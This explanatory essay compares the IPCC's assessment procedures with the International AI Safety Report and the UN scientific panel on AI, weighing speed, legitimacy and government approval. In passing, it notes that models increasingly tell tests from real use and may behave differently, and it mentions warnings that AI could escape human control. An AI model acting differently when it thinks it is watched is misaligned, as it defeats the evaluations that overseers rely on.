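# International scientific assessment of AI risks and capabilities

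## What scientific assessments for governments are and how the climate panel works

A scientific assessment is a structured review, by a group of experts, of the existing research on a question that governments face. The experts gather published work rather than doing new research, judge how reliable it is, and report what it supports and where evidence is lacking. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has been the standing body for this work on climate change since 1988. Artificial intelligence now has two such assessments. Independent experts have written the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) since 2024, with the backing of governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which published its *Preliminary Report* that July. Governments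 and researchers disagree about how to organise such work, and much of the disagreement is about how closely to follow the IPCC.

Assessment is easily confused with research, advice and regulation. The question of whether a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon shows how they differ. A laboratory that gives volunteers a model and measures how far they get is doing research. A group that collects all such trials, weighs their flaws and states what they show together is doing an assessment. An adviser who tells a minister that companies ought to run these tests before every release is giving advice, and a parliament that makes the tests compulsory is regulating. In the second full edition of the Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models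 would meaningfully help novices. They left it to others to decide whether a law should require those safeguards.

This restraint is usually called "policy-relevant, not prescriptive", meaning that an assessment informs decisions but does not recommend a policy. The IPCC (2013), in its procedures for reports, uses the words "policy-relevant but policy-neutral" for its summary for policymakers, the short version written for governments. For example, IPCC findings contributed to the 2015 Paris Agreement's commitment to try to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters article, but governments made the commitment. The boundary is less clear than the phrase suggests, because someone has to choose which questions the experts will answer, and governments care a great deal about that choice.

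### The evidence dilemma

The Safety Report deals with general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind today's chatbots and agents (programs that carry out work in many steps with little supervision). Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, is advancing quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that in early 2026 agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

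Evidence about risk arrives more slowly than that, and some of it has become harder to get because models more often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma: acting before the evidence is clear may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN Panel's version emphasizes the danger of delay, saying that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

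A scientific assessment can show a government how complete the evidence is. This doesn't remove the dilemma, but it makes the government less likely to legislate against a danger nobody has demonstrated, or to overlook one that researchers have already documented. It only works if the assessment is reasonably up to date, which is difficult under the climate panel's model.

### How the IPCC produces a report

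The IPCC's members are governments. Any member state of the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization may join, and 195 countries belong. Under the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*, they take all major decisions in plenary sessions. They also elect a Bureau to oversee the work. Three working groups each write one volume of an assessment report. The first covers the physical science, the second impacts and adaptation, and the third mitigation. A shorter synthesis report then brings the three volumes together.

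Work on a volume starts with a scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate the participants, the working group's part of the Bureau selects them, and together they draft an outline. The plenary then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget. Governments agreed the outlines for the current, seventh assessment in Hangzhou in February 2025, at a session that closed more than 30 hours late, according to IISD's *IPCC agrees working group report outlines, no decision on delivery timeline*. Disputes over wording take up some of the time. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the role of states in the IPCC, mentions governments that have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", in some cases because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of warming. The agreed outline still leaves authors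 a lot of room, and from that point they draft on their own.

Next comes the choice of authors. Governments and observer organisations put forward names, but the working group's Bureau makes the selection and may go beyond the lists. The rules tell it to aim for a range of scientific views, a mix of newcomers and old hands, gender balance, and at least one author from a developing country in each group, normally two or more. For the first volume of the Sixth Assessment, on physical science, nominations closed in October 2017 and the Bureaus met to choose in January 2018. The IPCC lists 234 experts from 64 countries:

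- 31 coordinating lead authors, who lead the chapters
- 167 lead authors
- 36 review editors, who check that the authors give reviewers' comments proper consideration

About 41% came from developing countries and economies in transition, and 63% had never worked on an IPCC report before. The IPCC did not pay any of them a salary for the work.

The authors rely mainly on peer-reviewed literature and must justify any unpublished material they use. They must describe conflicting scientific views that have significant support, and use calibrated language, which assigns fixed terms to fixed degrees of probability or confidence. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Experts and governments then review a revised draft at the same time, for at least eight weeks, and each government submits one integrated set of comments. Governments also comment in writing on the summary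 alone in a further round. After the plenary has accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so outsiders can see what a government requested in writing and how the authors responded.

For the first volume of the Sixth Assessment, the authors assessed more than 14,000 publications. The volume is around 3,000 pages long, according to the *In-depth Q&A* from the climate news site Carbon Brief. By the IPCC's count, 1,891 expert reviewers and 47 governments took part in the review. They sent 23,462 comments in the first round, 51,387 in the second and 3,158 in the last. The total of 78,007 is about 26 comments for every page of the finished volume.

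The process ends with two forms of endorsement defined by the IPCC, approval and acceptance. Approval applies to the summary for policymakers. Government delegates meet as the working group and go through the text line by line until they agree on every sentence, while coordinating lead authors advise on whether each change still matches the chapters. In 2021 this took two weeks and was done by video link for the first time. The plenary cannot later change a summary that the working group has approved. Acceptance applies to the full report. Delegates do not discuss it line by line, but they signify that the whole presents "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view". The report's cover must state that the working group accepted the report but did not approve it in detail.

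The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters. After a chapter is accepted, they may make only minor edits and changes that bring it into line with the summary. So the chapters constrain what delegates can write, but a sentence that delegates have negotiated can also lead authors to adjust a chapter. Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown a sentence it agreed to, but the bargaining may weaken the text.

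A full cycle takes five to seven years. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* quotes Antigua and Barbuda's delegation as saying that the last two took around six and a half. A shorter gap within the cycle matters most for AI. The Bureaus chose the first volume's authors at the end of January 2018, the IPCC gives 31 January 2021 as the cut-off for the literature they assessed, and the volume came out in August 2021. An AI report on that schedule would take three years to reach its literature cut-off, and the systems it described would be half a year out of date when it was published.

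The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and the IPCC (2026) plans to release its synthesis report by late 2029, but governments still disagree about when the three volumes before it should appear. In the first cycle, that decision took seven months, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. This time, governments have failed to agree at six in-person sessions in a row. The latest, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, ended with four options under consideration. The last volume would appear in September 2028 under the fastest option and in July 2029 under the slowest, according to Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group. Delegates met again online in early December, when they agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable decision again, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*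 (2026) reported.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The most widely used justification for so laborious a procedure comes from research on environmental assessments. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, argued that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they make the information credible, salient and legitimate at once. *From regional climate models to usable information*, a later paper on climate modelling, defines these terms. Information is credible if it meets the scientific community's standards of plausibility and technical adequacy, salient if it is relevant to decision-makers' needs, and legitimate if the process behind it is unbiased and fair and takes account of the values and interests of those concerned.

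*Information as Influence*, a 2002 working paper by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, added that the three qualities are judgements that audiences make, and that different audiences may judge the same document differently. A report can be credible to a ministry in London and suspect to one in Delhi. People who use these terms as a checklist often omit this point. *Global environmental assessments* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2006) compared a number of assessments and concluded that the three qualities matter for how much influence an assessment has. This evidence comes from case studies, all of them environmental. It is a good reason to ask the same questions about AI, but the answers may differ.

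One paragraph in the second volume of the IPCC's Fourth Assessment (2007) failed one of the three tests, credibility. It gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, a date with no sound scientific source. The IPCC disowned the date in January 2010. It then invited the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review its procedures, and made a number of improvements as a result, according to Hicks and Ward's guide to how the IPCC writes its reports.

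The standard example for salience is the US National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, which studied acid rain throughout the 1980s. Its science was good, but its final integrated assessment came out in 1991, too late to inform the law on sulphur emissions that Congress had passed the year before.

In 1990 the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, produced a ranking of countries by greenhouse gas emissions whose legitimacy was disputed. It placed India, China and Brazil near the top. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi disputed some of the data, but they objected mainly to a choice that further measurement could not have settled. The institute had credited each country with a share of the planet's natural absorption of these gases in proportion to its emissions, whereas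 a share based on population would have made India look far better.

The tests can also conflict, as the current dispute over the IPCC timetable shows. More than 30 countries in a group called the High Ambition Coalition want the next volumes ready before the UN climate talks of November 2028, when governments will review progress towards the Paris goals. India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Russia and China want more time, so that scientists from countries with fewer resources can publish their work before the cut-off and take part as authors. The coalition's argument is based on salience and the other countries' on legitimacy, though those countries may also have other motives. A faster schedule would improve salience but weaken legitimacy somewhat, and better science would not remove that trade-off.

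### The two AI bodies and four positions

Clark and colleagues write that an institution can strike such balances through its rules on who takes part, how it frames the issue, and what it covers. The two AI bodies have made different choices on these points, as the table shows, but neither has adopted the IPCC's central practice of letting governments approve the wording.

| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
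|---|---|---|
| Founder | Governments at the AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | UN General Assembly, resolution 79/325 |
| Authors | Over 30 writers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations | Independent scientists and other experts from all five UN regions |
| Scope | Emerging risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, in seven domains |
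| Who controls the text | The Chair and the writing team | The Panel's members |
| Frequency | About once a year, with short Key Updates in between | Once a year, with thematic briefs on single subjects in between |

Supporters of an intergovernmental AI panel modelled on the IPCC argue that governments act on findings they have agreed to, and that only formal agreement will commit them to a shared account of the facts. Defenders of an expert-led report reply that writers who don't need governments' consent can keep pace with the technology and state unwelcome findings plainly. Supporters of a universal UN body argue that AI affects every country, and that most countries have little reason to trust an assessment commissioned by a few rich ones. Others oppose any central body because experts disagree so much about AI that an official synthesis may fix a consensus too early, while competing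 independent reviewers can expose one another's mistakes.

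## The case for an intergovernmental panel on AI modelled on earlier assessment bodies

The main argument for an "IPCC for AI" is that governments would find it much harder to dismiss findings whose wording their own delegates had negotiated and accepted. A minister who dislikes what independent scientists have found can reply that the government never agreed to it.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest version of this case. It came out of a workshop run by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin School. The paper proposes that scientists and policymakers write a UN report on AI together, much as they do in the IPCC, and it treats the negotiation as valuable in addition to the text. The officials who take part also make policy at home and meet in other international forums,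 so they would bring to those meetings a working knowledge of the evidence and of each other. A panel that keeps governments at a distance loses this benefit. Policymakers may also find its conclusions irrelevant, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out.

The IPCC's history only partly supports the argument. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of its special report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The American delegation was willing to note it but said that welcoming it would imply endorsement. Approval therefore did not stop four governments from distancing themselves from the report, but they disputed the wording of the conference's response rather than the findings.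 Limiting the dispute in this way may be the most that approval can achieve.

Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that the IPCC's success may be hard to repeat. Later bodies of the same kind have not gained its standing, the IPCC itself has become more politicised, and intergovernmental institutions are often gridlocked.

### What the proposals would have built

Canada and France were the first governments to try to set up an intergovernmental panel on AI. In June 2018, they called for an international study group in the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018). By December they had named it the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence and given it a mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published. The panel would draw on scientists, companies, civil society and governments, and would write assessments when its members asked for them. A Social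 Science Research Council digest of a WIRED article describes the panel as modelled on the IPCC.

The United States was at first the only G7 member that declined to join, but it became a founding member in 2020, by which time the body was called the Global Partnership on AI. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), the name changed because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change. This is one commentator's account, and its order of events looks wrong, because in the WIRED article the new name was already in use while the United States was still refusing to join. If the motive is right, the founders probably changed the name to persuade the United States to join.

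The work also changed, and assessment largely disappeared from it. In the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), published by the UK government, fourteen countries and the European Union promised to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied projects. They set up working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

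Brookings attributes the partnership's later troubles to three causes. Centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw all the substantive work, so other members felt that Canada and France were in control. Budget contributions were small, voluntary or in kind, and staff kept leaving. The experts thought their role was to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that policy was for governments to decide. The partnership did grow to 29 members before it merged in 2024 with the AI work of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

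This is a poor test of the IPCC model, because the members never met to agree on an assessment. But it shows that governments can found a body and still feel little ownership of what it produces. Brookings suggests that another such body would need at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 revived the idea. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, proposed the body with the widest range of tasks. The observatory would keep a global database of AI incidents and a register of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects. Working groups would study AI's impact on jobs, education, media and health care, and an annual report would include forecasts for the next two or three years. The observatory would also offer governments model laws. These are prescriptive, although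 Mulgan and colleagues say they want facts and analysis more than prescription, and a government that disliked a model law would have a reason to doubt the observatory's incident figures.

The same month, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) examined the idea of a Commission on Frontier AI. The paper's eleven authors included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the Safety Report. They argued that some dangers may call for international action before anything has gone wrong, and that governments can't prepare together without an accepted account of where the technology is heading. But they also thought that a commission with broad political representation might fail to build a scientific consensus, and that less formal panels might cope better with the pace of change.

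The proposal that relied most on the IPCC's name was for an expert panel, and it borrowed the least from the IPCC's design. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, a Financial Times article written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Suleyman (2023) called for an International Panel on AI Safety run by computer scientists and researchers, with no diplomats or political appointees. Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out design principles. The panel would have no regulatory powers, would have stable funding, and would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt able to share detailed information. Suleyman then ran the AI company Inflection, and another of the seven authors, Dario Amodei, runs Anthropic, both companies that the panel would study.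 The proposal presented the IPCC as a body of scientists that stays clear of politics. Scientists do write the IPCC's chapters, but governments own the organisation and approve the summaries, and the argument about disowning depends on that government role.

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts the UN convened in 2023, recommended a panel of 30 to 50 scientists serving in a personal capacity, at first for three to five years. They would write an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could serve the UN's development goals, and ad hoc reports on new risks. The advisory body cited the IPCC and other precedents but found none perfectly suited to AI and advised against copying any directly. According to Minkara (2026), the UN Panel resulted directly from this recommendation.

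By the autumn of 2024, Pouget and colleagues were unusual in wanting governments to help write the text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which had taken part in that workshop, worked out a detailed version of this idea the next year in its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Under the proposal, a council of states could change the wording of the experts' annual report if two-thirds of its members agreed. States that still objected could add a footnote, but no single government could hold up a sentence the way it can at the IPCC.

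| Proposal | Who would write | What governments would do with the text |
|---|---|---|
| International Panel on AI (2018) | Experts from science, industry, civil society and government | Request it |
| Global AI Observatory (2023) | Mainly scientists, from member organisations' nominations | Use it to design laws |
| Commission on Frontier AI (2023) | Mostly scientific experts, in working groups | Approve key documents line by line, if legitimacy is the main concern |
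| International Panel on AI Safety (2023) | Computer scientists and researchers | Read it |
| UN advisory body's panel (2024) | 30 to 50 experts in a personal capacity | Discuss it at a policy dialogue |
| Carnegie and Oxford Martin workshop paper (2024) | Scientists and policymakers together, with a separate report by independent academics | Co-write the UN report, and at most endorse the questions for the separate one |
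| Oxford Martin proposal (2025) | An expert committee | Amend it by a two-thirds vote, footnote dissent and approve it |

### Other assessment bodies

The ozone panels are another precedent besides the IPCC, and the best example of how governments can acquire a stake in an assessment without negotiating its wording. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that controls chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, requires governments to review the controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels before each review. Ho and colleagues list the panel on atmospheric science as a possible model for AI, but the one on technology and economics may be more instructive. Its committees include engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals, because they know whether a refrigerator or an asthma inhaler will work without them.

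Governments negotiate over what to do after the ozone panels report, but they do not approve the reports line by line. They can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers without each country ratifying the change. In 1987 they agreed to halve the use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). By 1992 they had agreed that developed countries would stop producing them by 1996. The panels were not the only reason for the tighter limits, since substitutes were also quickly becoming available, but governments had regular opportunities to act on the panels' findings.

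As in the ozone case, engineers at AI companies know things that nobody outside does, but the companies' incentives are different. Once governments had decided to restrict CFCs, a firm with a good substitute gained by showing that it worked. No treaty sets a comparable deadline for AI developers, and a developer's engineer who served on the panel would be helping to judge their employer's main product.

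The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, bars scientists with conflicts of interest from drafting or voting on its evaluations, though it may invite some of them to supply information and lets companies send observers. IARC working groups judge hazard, meaning whether something can cause cancer, rather than risk, meaning how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter. In 2015 a working group put processed meat in the same top category as tobacco smoking because the evidence that it can cause cancer was strong enough, even though smoking kills far more people.

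This distinction between hazard and risk would be useful for AI. A model that can give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon is a hazard. The risk depends on how often somebody would succeed, given the safeguards, the laboratory skills required and the number of people who would try, which is much harder to estimate. A panel could report on hazards fairly quickly if it made clear that it was not estimating risks, though IARC's experience suggests that many readers would still confuse the two.

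In March 2015 an IARC working group classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. That November the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. They differed partly because IARC uses only publicly available studies, whereas the European regulator also had unpublished ones from manufacturers. An AI panel would likewise have to decide whether to use evidence that only companies hold and outsiders cannot check. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would also exclude many of the people who know frontier AI best, which is a bigger problem than in fields where less of the research takes place inside companies.

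The biodiversity platform IPBES is the body most similar to the IPCC. Governments agree the scope and outline of each assessment and approve its summary, although Pouget and colleagues say this scrutiny is usually less detailed than the IPCC's. IPBES forms working groups when it needs them and dissolves them afterwards. It also accepts indigenous and local knowledge and "grey literature", such as government and charity reports that have not been peer reviewed. An AI panel would need a similar rule, because much of the important research on AI is never peer reviewed. According to Pouget and colleagues, this flexibility has made IPBES's work somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy, and a 2019 review suggested that IPBES should do more to feed its work into policy. Ho and colleagues recommend that an AI panel, like IPBES, have a founding document that sets out common terms so that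 researchers from different fields can combine their findings.

Governments have the lightest role in the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). They supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but they don't approve the final reports. The General Assembly then passes resolutions acknowledging the reports, which adds to their authority. Pouget and colleagues think this model would suit AI less well because radiation science is fairly stable, UNSCEAR avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of nuclear technology, and only 31 countries sit on the committee. The UN still chose something closer to UNSCEAR than to the IPCC when it created the UN Panel. An important difference is that governments have radiation measurements to supply, but most have little data of their own on frontier AI.

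### Whether the comparison with climate holds

When the IPCC began work in 1988, physicists had known for more than a century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and instruments had measured its concentration in the air continuously since 1958. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting which new abilities a larger model will have or how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Ho and colleagues mention the problem in a footnote, but it may be the most serious objection to copying the IPCC. Line-by-line approval by government delegates is tolerable in climate science because authors can refuse a change that their chapter doesn't support, and the chapter rests on a large, settled discipline. An AI chapter might rest on a handful of tests that experts dispute, and a delegate who wanted a softer sentence could usually find a respectable researcher who agreed.

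AI data are also concentrated in fewer organisations than climate data. Weather stations and satellites produce records that scientists anywhere can examine. Pouget and colleagues note that nobody systematically collects or publishes information on what AI systems can do and how they affect people, and that companies guard much of it for commercial reasons. Most of those companies are in two rival countries. UN News (2026), reporting the UN Panel's findings, states that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and that companies from the two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Under an IPCC procedure, American and Chinese delegates would negotiate sentences about their own firms' products, using evidence that other delegations could not see. Oil-exporting countries have a similar conflict of interest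 in climate negotiations, but they do not control the temperature records.

Speed is another problem for an AI panel. An estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles stays useful for years, while a statement about what the best AI agents can do may be wrong within months. AI also touches national strategy more directly than climate science does, which gives governments more reason to fight over a report's wording and delay it further.

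The science of AI risk is weak, but Ho and colleagues suggest that a commission could help to build the field by holding workshops and publishing research agendas. Climate policy also suggests that an assessment can be useful before the science is complete. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, stated that observations were unlikely to show the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more, yet governments adopted the UN climate convention two years later. However, the report also stated with certainty that the greenhouse effect existed and that emissions would strengthen it. AI researchers have no comparably firm findings about the most serious risks.

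Proposals for obtaining information that AI companies keep secret depend on the companies' goodwill. Suleyman and Schmidt expected that a trusted panel would lead companies to disclose more even before any law required it, and that the panel could otherwise collect what was already public. Pouget and colleagues propose that intermediaries, perhaps the government AI safety institutes, take sensitive data from companies and aggregate or anonymise it before publication. Their evidence that companies would cooperate is one workshop participant's remark that industry was interested. Companies may well take part, but they can choose which results to share as long as the arrangement is voluntary.

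The best answer to the problem of speed is to divide the work. Pouget and colleagues propose that the UN and its member states produce a broad report over several years, covering benefits as well as risks, while independent scientists publish at least once a year on the most advanced systems. This seems right as far as it goes, but it implies that governments cannot jointly write a timely account of frontier AI, the subject that prompted most of the calls for an IPCC for AI. The case for governments writing reports together remains strong for subjects where evidence builds up over years, such as the effects of AI on employment or education.

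Several features of the older bodies would work even in a fast, expert-led report. Governments can agree on the list of questions at the start, which gives them some ownership and adds little time once drafting has begun. They can also nominate authors and let scientists select them. A panel can publish every review comment and the authors' reply, as the IPCC does, and set rules for judging work that has not been peer reviewed, as IPBES does. Requiring consensus on every sentence and taking five to seven years per cycle would not be suitable, at least for frontier AI.

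An AI panel cannot copy the earlier bodies' link to a treaty. The ozone panels and the IPCC both inform governments that meet regularly to make binding decisions or review their commitments. The UN advisory body hoped that its panel would inform its policy dialogue much as the IPCC informs the annual climate conference, but the Global Dialogue that governments later created is a forum for discussion. As long as that remains so, governments have less reason to fight over an AI panel's summary than over one from the IPCC, so their approval would be easier to obtain but would commit them to less.

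## The case for an expert-led report: the International AI Safety Report

An assessment can also give scientists the final say over its wording. They write the text, governments comment on drafts, and the scientists decide how to respond. Supporters of this form argue that a small team under one chair can publish within months, while its findings are still roughly true, and that no government can strike out a sentence it dislikes. The Safety Report's record mostly supports these arguments.

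Governments called for the report at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the interim edition, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out six months later, in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, came out in late January 2025, a month later than planned. It appeared eight weeks after the writers had finished, while the IPCC takes about six months to publish a finished report.

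Some of the Safety Report's speed comes from doing less. Seventeen people wrote the interim edition, while the IPCC volume was far longer and had more than ten times as many authors. The second full edition also took about a year, with planning from February to July 2025 and publication in February 2026. Still, nominees from about 30 governments commented on each edition without slowing it to anything like the IPCC's pace.

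Even eight weeks was long enough for the evidence to change. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3, which did much better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front of the report saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments. He needed no government's consent to add the note, whereas an IPCC author who learned something important after the approval session could not have put it into the summary.

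Citing security analyses by AI companies, the 2026 edition says that "state-associated groups" were using AI tools in cyber operations. Governments might have fought over that sentence, since some of those that advise on the report have publicly accused one another of hacking. If they had to approve the report line by line, any of them could have held up the sentence until the writers removed the reference to states. Under the report's actual process, their nominees could object, but the writers could keep the sentence.

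### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, proposed the report a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said that the way governments had set up the IPCC inspired the idea, and that every country had committed to nominate experts. Those experts became advisers, however, and the UK chose Yoshua Bengio to run the project. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and was a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board.

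The terms are in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a one-page statement that the UK issued as chair of the summit. Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI. The report would summarise existing research, identify priorities for new work and make no policy recommendations. The UK would supply the secretariat. The statement is a weaker foundation than the treaty behind the ozone panels or the UN resolution behind the UN Panel. It provided for one report, in time for the next summit, and contained no budget.

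The series has continued because later summits provided occasions to publish new editions. Bengio's team presented the interim edition in Seoul in May 2024 and the first full edition in Paris in February 2025, and timed the second full edition for the New Delhi summit in February 2026. A minister from each host country signed a foreword. In the 2026 edition, both Bengio and the Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, still traced the mandate to Bletchley Park, more than two years earlier.

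The number of contributors grew with each edition:

| Edition | Experts in total | Writers, excluding the Chair | Who nominated advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 17 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full, January 2025 | 96 | 30 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| Second full, February 2026 | Over 100 | 33 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

The totals include advisers, so the group that drafts the text is much smaller than they suggest. The 2026 edition refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is easy to misread as over 30 countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) gives the exact figure of 29 nations and three organisations. The missing country is the United States, which still had a nominee in July 2025.

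### Who does what

The rules come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which sets out principles and procedures. The UK wrote them for the first report and was still publishing them in July 2025, during work on the second. The rules give the Chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording.

The power to set the report's scope matters. For the 2026 edition, Bengio's team consulted widely and then narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered. At the IPCC, a change like that would need the plenary's agreement.

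The Chair appoints the writers, who begin the drafting. As lead writers in 2026, Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria directed the work with Bengio. Under them were three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 other contributors from universities, think tanks and research groups. The writers had differing views. They included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who is known for his scepticism about claims of imminent, transformative AI, and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who studies how AI might rapidly speed up its own development.

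Specialists outside the team read early drafts. The writers then combine the chapters and send the whole draft to three sets of reviewers:

- The senior advisers are researchers whom the Chair appoints. There were 24 in 2026, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many such predictions.
- The Expert Advisory Panel consists of the people whom governments and international organisations nominate. It must meet at least twice for each report, with the Chair presiding.
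- Companies and civil society groups send comments too. In 2026 they included 18 companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and about 30 other organisations, such as RAND and the Ada Lovelace Institute. For the interim edition, the secretariat had thanked only five organisations, all of them British.

Some members of the Expert Advisory Panel speak for a ministry and others mainly for themselves. On the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025, China's nominee was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan's was an executive at Sony, and the United States' was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The panel has the most influence at the beginning and end of the writing process. Bengio wrote that in 2024 its members helped shape the report's scope and later commented on the full draft.

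The secretariat collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting changes. It is based in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and shares the work with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. In 2026 nine of its named staff came from the British institute and five from Mila. Most of their work is administrative, but under the rules the secretariat also advises the Chair on which writers to recruit and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. The British government has no vote on the wording, but its staff are much closer to the drafting than those of any other government.

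If panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat try to help them reach agreement. If that fails, the Chair decides. Members then see a near-final version, and any who still object may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim edition has a page headed "Differing views" at the back, but neither of the full editions lists one in its contents. Members may have had fewer objections by then, or they may have accepted changes to the text instead; the published documents do not show which.

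### What full discretion means

Each edition states that the independent experts who wrote it had "full discretion" over its content, so no government, company or adviser can require a change. The panel gives "technical feedback only", and the writers decide which reviewers' comments to incorporate. Bengio wrote in the forewords to the interim and first full editions that the UK's agreement to the scientists' complete independence was important to him.

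The writers had discretion only within a remit set by governments, which had already decided that the report would deal with advanced AI and would not recommend policies. Bengio and colleagues describe this discretion as joint, but under the rules the Chair has the final say on every sentence.

According to the disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the report "does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair", any other contributor or any government that supported it, yet the Chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it. (The two earlier editions left out "necessarily".) These statements are compatible if the Chair's job resembles that of an encyclopaedia editor. As Chair, Bengio is responsible for whether the report summarises the evidence fairly, and he may personally believe that a risk is larger or smaller than the evidence yet shows.

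Under this arrangement, readers know who is responsible for a bad sentence, whereas responsibility for an IPCC summary is shared by its authors and all the delegations that approved it. But the arrangement also gives one scientist, selected by one government, a great deal of power over an international document. Bengio has strong public views on the dangers of AI, and readers who distrust those views have only the reviewers and the writers' integrity as safeguards. The range of opinion among the senior advisers helps, but like the reviewers, they can only advise.

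### Whether a report that binds nobody is enough

The main objection to the expert-led form is that governments have not adopted the report, so it does not bind them, and the disclaimer makes its findings easy to disown. Ministers praised the report warmly in its forewords, but their praise does not commit their governments to anything.

Defenders can reply that the IPCC's summaries do not bind anyone either, as the dispute at Katowice showed. There is also no treaty on frontier AI for a summary to inform, so having governments approve one would delay it by months and soften its wording, with little benefit to them for now.

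The report has other ways to reach governments. They asked for it, and their nominees read it before publication. The UK's notice also tasks panel members with sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries, and several are well placed to do so. Canada's nominee is its chief science adviser, and France's in July 2025 was its national coordinator for AI. Bengio expects coordination between governments to begin informally. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* interview before the New Delhi summit, he said he did not expect the summit to produce treaties but thought such meetings helped countries coordinate.

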